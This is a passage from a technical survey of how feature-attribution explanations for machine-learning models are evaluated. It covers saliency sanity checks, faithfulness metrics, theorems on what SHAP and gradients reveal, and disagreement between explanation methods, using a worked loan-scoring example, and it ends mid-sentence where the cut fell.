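A less demanding test checks whether an explanation of a trained model changes when someone destroys what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) does this in two ways. The first replaces a network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original ones. The second shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them, so that it learns nothing that holds for new images. A method passes if its maps change substantially.

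The gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, which scores image regions from the slopes at a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. An engineer could not use them to find a fault in a network, because a network with random weights would produce nearly the same map.

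The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how similarity is measured. If the comparison ignores the signs of the scores, the maps for the trained and randomised networks stay similar, and the outline of a bird is still visible after many layers are randomised. If it keeps the signs, the rank correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are randomised. The picture's shapes remain visible because the method multiplies an average slope by the difference between the pixel and its baseline, so a black pixel with a black baseline scores 0 whatever the weights are.

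*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that these results depend on the images and the task. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a good map for the trained network highlights the object, but a map for a random network may do the same because there is little else to highlight. The study therefore used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Each network's maps focused on the object it was trained to name and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and the ordinary gradient both passed this version of the test, so the sanity checks gave no reason to prefer either.

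The criticism weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but the original observation still holds. On ordinary photographs, a user could not have told from its maps whether the network was trained or random, and would have had no warning of this. A pass is even weaker evidence than a failure, because if a method computed the gradient correctly and then swapped the scores of two features, its scores would change as much as the gradient's when the weights were randomized.

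### Data with a known answer

The most direct test would compare an attribution with the correct one, which researchers approximate using artificial data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treated the shape's pixels as the correct attribution. The backgrounds contain no information about the class and the networks were about 99% accurate, so they presumably relied on the shapes. But a network might recognise a square from a single corner, and an attribution that correctly highlighted only that corner would then score lower.

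Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, take the ground truth from the model's behaviour instead. They extend a collection of computer-drawn birds made of separate parts. To measure the importance of the wings, for example, they remove them and record the change in the network's output. The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered bird is not unusual input for the network.

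Even then, which method scores best depends on the measure used to compare attributions with the correct scores. On black-and-white silhouettes of the birds, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the highest overlap with the correct scores, 0.380 out of 1, and LIME had the lowest, 0.293. On a measure of how well the maps separate relevant pixels from irrelevant ones, where guessing gives 0.5, LIME scored highest at 0.932 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.510.

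For tabular data, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a network on three features, each with values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The correct score for a feature is the change in output when its value drops by one step.

| Method | Overlap with the correct scores |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.980 |
| LORE (based on rules) | 0.784 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.601 |
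| LIME | 0.560 |

They see significant limitations in current methods, but the table supports a narrower conclusion, because the answer key is the effect of one small step, which is almost exactly what a gradient measures. On the loan formula, the same key would be proportional to 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The gradient would score 1 and the Shapley values about 0.83, even though the Shapley values correctly divide the gap from the baseline. If the key were each feature's share of that gap, the Shapley values would score 1.

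Test results also depend on whether the method explains a probability or its log-odds. Delaunay planted logical rules in 86 test cases for models that return a probability for each option. For rules that either of two triggers could satisfy, Kernel SHAP recovered the interaction between the triggers in 57.1% to 82.1% of cases when explaining the probability, and in 89.3% to 100% when explaining the log-odds. One trigger already pushes the probability close to 1, so the second can barely raise it.

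### Three choices inside every measure

Shanklin and colleagues propose a common form for tests that run a fixed model on altered inputs, which excludes ROAR because ROAR changes the model. Each measure in this form consists of three choices: which altered inputs to run the model on (the comparisons), how far each response counts in the explanation's favour (the assessment), and how to combine the assessments into one number (the aggregation). Shanklin and colleagues rebuilt eight published measures in this form and proved that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

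| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The scores predict the fall in output | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of features set to the baseline | Groups with higher scores cause larger falls | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the named features | Large fall | Single comparison |
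| AOPC | Growing sets of top features altered | Large fall | Mean |
| Prediction gap, important features | Noise added to top features | Large change in either direction | Mean |
| Sufficiency | Only the named features | Small fall | Single comparison |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | High output | Mean |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Noise added to the other features | Small change in either direction | Mean |

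They also constructed a model with four features and three attributions for one of its predictions. The first attribution scores best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The example involves no randomness, and adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so odd model behaviour cannot explain why the rankings differ.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to faithfulness being incompletely specified. An explanation should be accurate about the model, but checking accuracy requires a definite claim, and a list of scores is not one. A reader can take the 4 beside high credit use as a prediction of what happens if she changes that feature alone, or as a place in a ranking. She can also take the top two features as a set that supports the decision by itself. Each reading needs a different test, and Shanklin and colleagues conclude that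 only the use of the explanation can determine which reading is right. They examine the notice that US lenders send with a refusal and find that its purpose determines some of these choices but not others.

### Noisy measures, invalid measures or different questions

The disagreement has two other possible explanations. The tests may be imperfect indicators of a single quantity, like several exams that measure the same skill. In that case, better tests would converge, and averaging several existing ones would already help. Alternatively, some tests may not measure faithfulness at all, in which case researchers should drop them.

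Earlier evidence suggested that tests of faithfulness do not all measure the same quantity. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that several popular measures correlate only weakly, so the best method on one is often the worst on another. Sarpong and Commey conclude that nobody should treat one measure as authoritative and that researchers should report the disagreements.

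*DocXEval*, a much larger comparison from October 2026, found more mixed results. Saifullah and colleagues applied 13 attribution methods to four models on eight datasets of documents, such as receipts and forms. They scored the methods on 17 measures, nine of which they class as measures of faithfulness, and checked whether the measures ranked the methods alike. AOPC, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and two related measures agreed strongly. Sensitivity-n correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65. Removing 20%, 40% or 60% of the features made little difference to the rankings, unlike in the loan example, where changing the size of the group reversed the result.

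Two measures, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with any of the others, and Saifullah and colleagues judged them unsuitable for these models. Infidelity gave nearly the same value to almost every method. Monotonicity gives an explanation 1 if the output changes steadily in one direction as features are removed and 0 otherwise, so slight noise in the curve produced a 0 most of the time. These are failures of measurement, because a test that gives every method the same score is uninformative whatever the explanations are used for.

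The agreement among the other measures is weaker evidence that they measure a single quantity than it seems, because they all replace features with the same baselines and so share whatever errors the baselines cause. The attribution methods use these baselines too. Occlusion, which slides a window over the document and records how the output changes when the window's contents are removed, ranked first for faithfulness, but it computes something close to what the deletion tests measure. Similarly, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP did best on a test of completeness, a property that both have by design. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) goes further and builds an attribution method that directly optimises the insertion and deletion curves. Because such scores depend on how the image is altered, the study evaluates its method with two kinds of alteration.

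A review of the field also supports dropping some measures. In *Unifying VXAI* (2025), Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues merged more than 400 ways to evaluate explanations into 41, and excluded four others as conceptually flawed or unrelated to any desirable property. Because they excluded so few, most of the disagreement must come from measures that pass such a check.

Shanklin and colleagues explain those disagreements better. In the loan example, the falls of 4 and 3 and of 4 and 5.5 are exact, so there is no noise to average away. The results differ because removing one feature and removing two are different experiments. But this explanation does not cover every disagreement. If two analysts want to know what the model would do without a certain word, and get different answers because one deletes it and the other masks it, at least one of them has a measurement problem. Shanklin and colleagues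 allow for this by saying that the choice of replacement may belong to the definition of faithfulness or to its measurement, depending on the setting.

A loan officer who suspects that one entry in the file is wrong can therefore choose between the two attributions without settling what faithfulness is in general. She needs to know how much the score would fall if she corrected only that entry, so she should test the attributions by removing one feature at a time, which favours the gradient. If she suspects errors in both the credit history and the credit use, she has to remove the two together, which favours the Shapley values.

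## What can be inferred about a model from its attributions

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by how much they already owe. It treats some borrowing as a sign of reliability and a lot of borrowing as a sign of strain, so the score is

$$f(t) = 3t - 2t^2,$$

where $t$ is the debt in units of \$10,000 and a higher score is better. An applicant owes \$10,000, and the baseline is a person with no debt. Her score is $f(1)=1$ and the baseline's is $f(0)=0$. With a single feature, completeness leaves only one possible attribution, +1, whichever method computes it.

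The attribution is correct, since she scores 1 point more than someone with no debt. But the slope at $t=1$ is −1, so more debt would lower her score, though she might conclude the opposite from the attribution. Borrowing another \$1,000 would lower her score to 0.88, while repaying \$2,500 would raise it to 1.125, the highest score the model gives.

The gradient gives the correct sign of the score's change for small changes in debt, but not for large ones. If she extended the slope of −1 to the baseline, she would expect clearing her debt to raise her score by 1, but doing so would lower it by 1. Each number can be used to answer one question about the model, and readers go wrong when they use it to answer another.

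### Inference as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat such an inference as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the attribution for one input and chooses between two claims about the model, for example that raising a feature raises the output near this input, or that it lowers it. She may use any rule for choosing based on the attribution, including a randomized one. Specificity is the probability that she accepts the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when it is true. Each is measured on the model for which her rule does worst.

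A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a fair coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. If she always accepts the second claim, she has 0 and 1. Any form of guessing gives a total of 1, and the theorem says that no rule based on a complete and linear attribution can do better:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1.$$

Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of one-feature curves, each feature's score depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear.

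The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies nearby but outside the range the reader is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, a single suitable customer is enough. Second, the reader cannot rule out models that behave in either of the two ways inside the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions, so knowing only that the model is a neural network does not rule them out.

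The proof constructs two models with the same attribution. The baseline is again 0 and the input is 1, and the reader asks about values between 0.9 and 1.1. The first model is $t-1$ everywhere. The second rises in a straight line from −1 at $t=0$ to 0.1 at $t=0.9$, and then follows $1-t$. Both models output 0 at the input and −1 at the baseline, so both have an attribution of +1. Raising $t$ from 1 raises the output of the first model but lowers the output of the second. If the reader's rule accepts "raises" with probability $q$ when the attribution is +1, it does so for both models, so its specificity is at most $q$ and its sensitivity at most $1-q$.

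Bilodeau and colleagues can combine any behaviour near the input with any score, not just +1, by changing the slope of the line outside the range. For a model with several features, they add up one such curve per feature. Because the attribution method is linear, they can adjust each feature's score separately.

The models in this proof are therefore additive, so even for an additive model, the scores do not show the effect of a small change. The gradient is better for small changes because it does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds to a feature from one that barely does, if the range is small enough.

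They see consequences for medical research, where one study of cancer trials used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria affected the measured benefit of treatment, and took values close to zero to mean no effect. The theorem as stated does not apply directly, because it concerns continuous features and a criterion is either in force or not. But large effects can also cancel to give a Shapley value of zero when features are on or off, as they did for the existing bank customer.

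### How often the sign misleads

The theorem is about a rule's worst case, so misleading models might still be rare. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a simple family, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with a fixed power $n \ge 2$ and $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At the input $x=1$, with a baseline where $x$ averages 0 and $x^n$ averages between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of the models.

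For example, let $n=2$ and let the baseline consist of two past cases, at −0.8 and 0.8. The attribution is

$$f(1) - \tfrac12\big[f(-0.8)+f(0.8)\big] = 0.36a - 1,$$

and the slope at the input is $2a-1$. The slope is positive once $a$ exceeds 0.5, but the attribution is positive only once $a$ exceeds about 2.8. About 31% of the models fall in between, and for these the attribution is negative even though raising $x$ raises the output. Only about 3 models in 1,000 have a positive attribution, so a reader who looks at the sign learns almost nothing.

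A reader who knows the model's family and the baseline, however, can identify the model completely from the size of the attribution. An attribution of −0.64 means $a=1$, so the slope is 1. A reader who knows only that the model is some neural network cannot make this calculation, so what she can infer from a score depends heavily on what she already knows about the model.

### What happened with trained networks

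Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether ordinary training avoids the problem, using five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location in bacteria and abalone age) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and the small photographs of CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 random test examples.

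They determined the right answers by running the networks. For each example, they made 20 copies in which one feature varied by up to 10% of its range in either direction. The two tasks were to say whether raising the feature raised the output on average, and whether the output varied unusually much across the copies. The second task matters for finding features that a model ought to ignore. They then tried 40 cut-offs for turning an attribution into an answer.

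SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing. Ranges between 1% and 50% gave similar results.

SHAP may have failed the direction task partly because of how the researchers read its scores. They took a high score to mean that raising the feature raises the output. But in a linear model, the interventional score is the weight times the feature's deviation from its average, so the score has the opposite sign to the weight for anyone below the average. If as many people are below the average as above it, this rule is no better than chance even for a linear model.

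Integrated Gradients has the same problem when the baseline is the average of the data. If the baseline is each feature's minimum, no value is below it, so the attribution keeps the sign of the feature's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the minimum generally worked better than the average, as we would expect from this explanation. They note that fairness studies have used attributions in the same way to decide which features to adjust, so the rule is realistic. But the experiments do not show how well SHAP would have worked for a reader who corrected for the baseline.

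The poor results on images need a different explanation, because the gradient requires no such correction. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers sampled ten pixels per test. Asking whether one pixel matters is much more fine-grained than asking whether a network relies on a watermark, so the results do not establish how well the methods would do on whole regions.

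### Running the model instead

Someone who can run the model doesn't have to infer its behaviour from attributions. A loan officer who wants to know what would happen if the applicant used less credit can set that feature to 0 and read the model's new score. This takes one run and doesn't require choosing a baseline or interpreting attributions.

Checking every value in a range takes more runs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than some rate $L$, and an auditor asks whether moving a feature by up to $\delta$ can change the output by at least $\varepsilon$. She draws $n$ values from the range at random and runs the model on each. If the model ignores the feature in that range, she never raises a false alarm. If it does not, Bilodeau and colleagues put her chance of noticing at

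$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n.$$

With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five runs give a 92% chance. If ten features can change together, the fraction is raised to the tenth power, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that reaching a chance of over 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs.

These figures assume that the auditor can sample on all sides of the point where the output changes most. If that point is at the edge of the range, she can sample on only one side, and the same calculation gives 11 runs for one feature. For ten features, with the point in a corner, it gives more than 22 million. A model that responded only in one corner would be unusual, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no method avoids this if it has to work for every model with a limited rate of change.

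Attributions are not an easier way round this. The limit on the rate of change does not solve the problem for SHAP or Integrated Gradients, as the two straight-line models above suggest, since neither has a slope steeper than 1.23. SHAP does not always take less work either. For the tables, Bilodeau and colleagues averaged over 100 background cases and 500 groups of features, which can mean 50,000 combinations for a single example.

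Running the model also requires access to it, which an applicant rarely has. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an outside auditor, or a group of users, who does not trust the provider's explanations. The auditor or users can request decisions and their explanations, pool the answers and check them for consistency. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the number of queries this check requires.

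### When an explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask more generally whether a reader can learn anything substantial about the model from an explanation, without fixing in advance what she wants to know. Their paper, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, is now titled *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

They begin with the class $\mathcal F$ of functions that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. The prediction $f(x_0)$ leaves her with the functions that give the same output at $x_0$, which they call $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$, of functions that also have the same explanation. To compare the two sets they use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions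 can fit random labels:

$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i)\Big].$$

Here the $x_i$ are $n$ random inputs, and each label $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For functions with values between −1 and 1, the complexity reaches its maximum of 1 if some function in the class can match any labels. An explanation is informative if

$$R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}).$$

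An attribution can rule out a few functions and still be uninformative. For example, a decision tree's gradient is 0 except at its splits, so learning that the gradient is 0 at $x_0$ rules out only the trees that split exactly there. The remaining trees can fit random labels as well as before. A faithful explanation can also be uninformative, since one that only repeats the prediction is entirely accurate about the model but tells the reader nothing new.

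Günther and colleagues apply the definition to gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. The last two do not assign scores. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies, such as "income above \$40,000 and no missed payments", where most cases that satisfy the rule get the same decision as the input. Its precision is the share of those cases that get that decision. A counterfactual explanation is another input that gets a different decision.

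| Explanation | Uninformative about | Informative about |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; polynomials of any degree; linear functions with small, steep wiggles | Linear functions; functions with bounded slope and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP (interventional) | Trees of any depth; additive models whose curves are trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth; functions that are constant on the cells of a known grid |
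| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual: some input with a different decision | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with bounded slope, if the output at the other input is given |
| Counterfactual: the nearest such input | | Trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

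The two explanations that work for every class in the table each describe a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor guarantees the decision throughout a box, and the nearest counterfactual guarantees that every input closer to $x_0$ gets the same decision as $x_0$. However, most software searches only for a nearby input with a different decision and does not establish that it is the nearest.

The results for SHAP are more surprising than those for gradients, because SHAP runs the model on inputs far from $x_0$. But except for the inputs used to compute the overall average, every altered input keeps at least one of the applicant's values. If the features are continuous, hardly any other customer shares one of these values exactly. A deep tree can therefore put each of those customers in a separate tiny region and give that region any output, without changing the applicant's SHAP values. A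 tree with three levels has at most eight regions, so it has far less freedom to do this. The argument does not apply to the loan example, where every feature is 0 or 1 and most customers share values with the applicant.

For gradients, limiting the slope is not enough, because the slope might reverse immediately beyond $x_0$. Limiting the curvature as well prevents this. In the debt example, suppose the reader knows that the slope never changes by more than 4 per unit of $t$. For a change of $h$ in the debt,

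$$\big|f(1+h)-f(1)-(-1)h\big| \le 2h^2.$$

She can now be sure that repaying any amount under \$5,000 would raise the score. The guarantee doesn't cover repaying exactly \$5,000, which in this model would leave the score unchanged, since $f(0.5)$ is also 1.

The provider can also certify such a limit near one applicant and leave the rest of the model unrestricted. Günther and colleagues prove that if all slopes are bounded, a gradient becomes informative when the provider also gives a radius around $x_0$ and a guarantee on how fast the gradient changes within it. They do not analyse Integrated Gradients, which they think might behave differently because its path crosses a larger region.

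### Whether real models escape the theorems

One objection to both sets of theorems is that the models people use are not arbitrary members of a huge class of functions. Training may favour smooth models, and a well-meaning developer has no reason to build one whose output rises up to an applicant's level of debt and falls just beyond it. Günther and colleagues answer that their results hold for honest developers too, because the reader still cannot tell from the explanation whether her model is one of the regular ones. The objection and the answer can both be right, since a loan officer may draw correct conclusions from most attributions and still be unable to recognise the exceptions.

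How common the exceptions are has to be measured, and the experimental results of Bilodeau and colleagues are mixed. The gradient succeeded on some tables, which suggests that those networks were fairly regular near the test cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that models of tabular data can be quite simple. They found no comparable regularity in the image networks, at least at the level of single pixels.

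Smooth models can be accurate, and Günther and colleagues cite image classifiers that combine high accuracy with low curvature. But if the class of smooth functions is rich enough to recognise photographs, knowing that a model is smooth leaves many possibilities open. The definition of informativeness requires only that the complexity fall, however slightly, so an explanation can meet it and still leave the reader's question unanswered.

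A linear model can be inferred completely from its attributions, because its weights can be calculated from the scores and the baseline. An additive model is harder to infer, because each SHAP value gives the height of one feature's curve at only one point, relative to the curve's average. If the curve can have any shape, a reader cannot infer its height at an income of \$51,000 from its height at \$50,000. Scores for many customers give more points on the curve, but a reader who connects those points is assuming that the curve does not jump between them.

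Another reply is that an explanation is meant to account for only one prediction. On that view, the +1 in the debt example is adequate because it describes how the applicant differs from someone with no debt. Günther and colleagues object that the methods compute explanations from the model's behaviour at other inputs, so an explanation inevitably contains some information about that behaviour. The reply also does not help much when someone wants to act on an explanation. The applicant wants to know her score after she repays part of her debt, which is a prediction for another input.

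### Guarantees that make SHAP informative

Recent work has looked for extra information that would justify the conclusions people want to draw from attributions, such as that a model hardly uses a feature. Researchers often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes a function that depends on a feature even though the feature's SHAP value is zero at every point where data can occur. The data lie on a ring, but SHAP also evaluates the function at points off the ring, and the function's outputs there exactly offset the feature's effect on the ring.

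As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently before computing SHAP values, so that one customer's age may end up beside another's income. The shuffled records include the combinations where an offsetting effect could otherwise go undetected. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for all such combinations if and only if the model's output on them does not depend on the feature. They also prove an approximate version for a model with $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1. If the average absolute SHAP value on shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$, some function that does not use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\epsilon$. A similar result holds for Kernel SHAP, with an added term for its sampling error.

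The approximate guarantee requires very small scores. Always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25 for any such model, so with ten features the bound improves on this only if the average score is below 0.0025. The error is also an average over shuffled records. If two features are strongly correlated, realistic customers may be rare among those records, and the error for them could be larger even if the average is small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better ways to select features, and offer the shuffling as a repair for people who use SHAP anyway.

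SHAP values that rise with a feature don't show that the predicted risk would rise with it, though this is another common conclusion. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The SHAP value for age is −0.22 for a 43-year-old patient and about zero for a 53-year-old. The doctor might infer that the first patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were older. But for one patient in the paper's data, the predicted risk fell when the researchers increased age and changed nothing else, even though the SHAP values for age rose with age among similar patients.

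A formula with two features shows how this can happen. Let the model be $f(a,b)=3a-4ab$ with a baseline of zeros. For patients with $b=1$, the Shapley value of $a$ is $a$ and that of $b$ is $-2a$, so the prediction is their sum, $-a$. As $a$ increases, its Shapley value rises but the prediction falls. A plot of the Shapley values of $a$ does not show that the Shapley value of $b$ changes too.

Under the proposal, each explanation comes with a card that states what the reader may conclude from it. The card could state, for example, that every SHAP value stays within a given tolerance throughout a region around the patient. By completeness, the prediction can then vary by no more than the sum of the tolerances. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values with this guarantee are informative even about complex models, if data can fall in the region and the tolerances are small enough.

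The certificate does not make the doctor's inference about age valid, because the model may still combine age with other features. The inference also requires each SHAP value to depend almost entirely on its own feature. If the variance of each SHAP value is on average at most $\varepsilon$ when its feature is held fixed, an additive model matches $f$ in the region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features ($d = 10$) and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, this bound allows a typical error of 0.1, which would be large for a probability.

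The card therefore also shows a direct check. In the heart disease example, the region is a box defined by the patient's 50 nearest neighbours. For points in this box, the provider varies the age, runs the model, and draws the largest and smallest changes in prediction as two dotted lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot as an approximate account of how the prediction changes with age. If they are far apart, as they were for the patient whose risk fell, the card includes a warning against reading the plot this way. Because the lines come from running the model at other ages, a doctor with access to the model could answer her question about this patient without the SHAP values.

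## When methods, models and explainers give different reasons

The gradient and the Shapley values highlighted different features for the loan applicant, but a loan officer who sees only one attribution cannot tell that another method might highlight others. The argument for acting on attribution scores relied on the assumption that defensible methods and equally good models would agree. Whether a conflict matters depends on whether it comes from the attribution method, the choice among equally accurate models, or the interests of whoever supplies the explanation.

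### How practitioners choose between methods

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Because different methods use different units, the interviewees rarely compared scores and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One interviewee had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

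The researchers turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require the same position, the same sign, or both. The other two compare how the two explanations order a chosen set of features. In the loan example, the gradient and the Shapley values have a feature agreement of 0 for the top two features, and their rankings have a correlation of −0.78.

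Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One model, a neural network, used seven features to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high or low risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these features were negatively correlated for several defendants. Yet the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients with gradient times input. For a model that sorts news articles, the share of the top 11 words that two methods ranked in the same position was mostly below 0.1. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP ranked patches of the image almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90, but the pixel rankings of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad were practically unrelated.

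In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners saw pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network and said which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. They cited a method's theory or how recently it was published in 33% of cases, and said that LIME or SHAP suits tabular data in 23%. In 32% of cases they preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, which selects for plausibility rather than faithfulness.

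Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The sample is too small to generalize to the profession, and measuring faithfulness would not have settled every case, because faithfulness tests also give conflicting results.

### Why no method is best everywhere

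Methods can disagree even when each works as intended. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all fit a simple model $g$ to the complex model $f$ around an input $x_0$:

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

Here $\mathcal G$ is a class of simple models, such as weighted sums, and $\xi$ is a random alteration of the input. The distribution $\mathcal Z$ of these alterations defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on an altered input. The methods differ only in their neighbourhood and in what they match.

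| Method | Neighbourhood | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small noise around the input | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Noise of a chosen size around the input | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Noise of a chosen size around the input | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | The line from a baseline of zeros to the input | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The very end of that line | Slopes |
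| Occlusion | One feature altered at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random groups of features switched off, weighted by closeness to the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random groups of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

This explains the pattern Krishna and colleagues found. SmoothGrad becomes the gradient as the noise shrinks, and Integrated Gradients becomes gradient times input as the line shrinks towards its end.

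Some disagreements arise only because the methods use different units. Suppose a model scores risk as $2m + 0.5q$, where $m$ is the number of missed payments and $q$ the number of inquiries. For an applicant with one missed payment and six inquiries, the gradient is 2 for missed payments and 0.5 for inquiries, while Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives 2 and 3. The rankings are opposite, but anyone who knows the applicant's record can convert one list into the other. Krishna and colleagues suspect that disagreement grows with model complexity because a true explanation becomes harder to find. Their measures would also count this harmless reversal as disagreement, even though the model is simple.

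Units do not explain everything, as a result that Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem makes clear. Let

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_x \ell(f,g,0,x)$$

be the largest error of the best simple model over all inputs. However well an explanation fits in one neighbourhood, there is another where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The explanation is itself a simple model, so it must be at least this wrong for some input, and any neighbourhood containing that input will expose the error. For the loan formula, every weighted sum is wrong by at least 1 point for some combination of features. The gradient's error shows up as soon as short history and high credit use are removed together.

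The theorem rules nothing out if $f$ is in $\mathcal G$, because $d(f,\mathcal G)$ is then 0 and one explanation can fit everywhere. Günther and colleagues make the related conjecture that a model has useful explanations for every case only if it is already simple.

The theorem alone does not show a practical problem, because a neighbourhood where an explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues therefore tested the methods on a network that predicts a country's life expectancy from 20 features. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, where less change was better. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Both alterations are ordinary, so the conflict does not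 require a contrived neighbourhood.

Han and colleagues recommend methods that would recover the model exactly if it were simple. These are the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous features, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no features. But this rule suits some questions better than others. For a weighted sum, Integrated Gradients returns each weight multiplied by the feature's value, so it fails the test for continuous features. Yet that product is the right answer for someone who wants to know why the applicant's score differs from that of a baseline of zeros.

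Another proposal is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanations as something developers can control during training. If training for agreement brings a model closer to a weighted sum, the explanations agree because the model is simpler. This training would not ensure that the explanations stay the same when the model is retrained.

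### Equally accurate models

Suppose a lender records income twice, from tax returns ($a$) and from bank statements ($b$). Each is measured in standard deviations from its average, and their correlation is 0.95. One model scores applicants by $0.7a + 0.3b$ and another by $0.3a + 0.7b$. If both records relate to repayment in the same way, the models are equally accurate. Their scores for the same applicant typically differ by about 0.13, while each model's scores have a standard deviation of about 1 across applicants. Yet the first model relies mainly on tax returns and the second on bank statements.

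Which model the lender gets can depend on chance. In gradient boosting, each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. If the random sample for the first tree slightly favours tax returns, that tree uses them and leaves little for later trees to learn from bank statements. A different sample could favour bank statements. The lasso can drop one of the two features, as it did with correlated genes. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the two features tend to receive similar credit.

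Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a theorem about such cases. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as their average absolute SHAP value. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$. The theorem assumes that for two correlated features $j$ and $k$, there are models $f$ and $f'$ with

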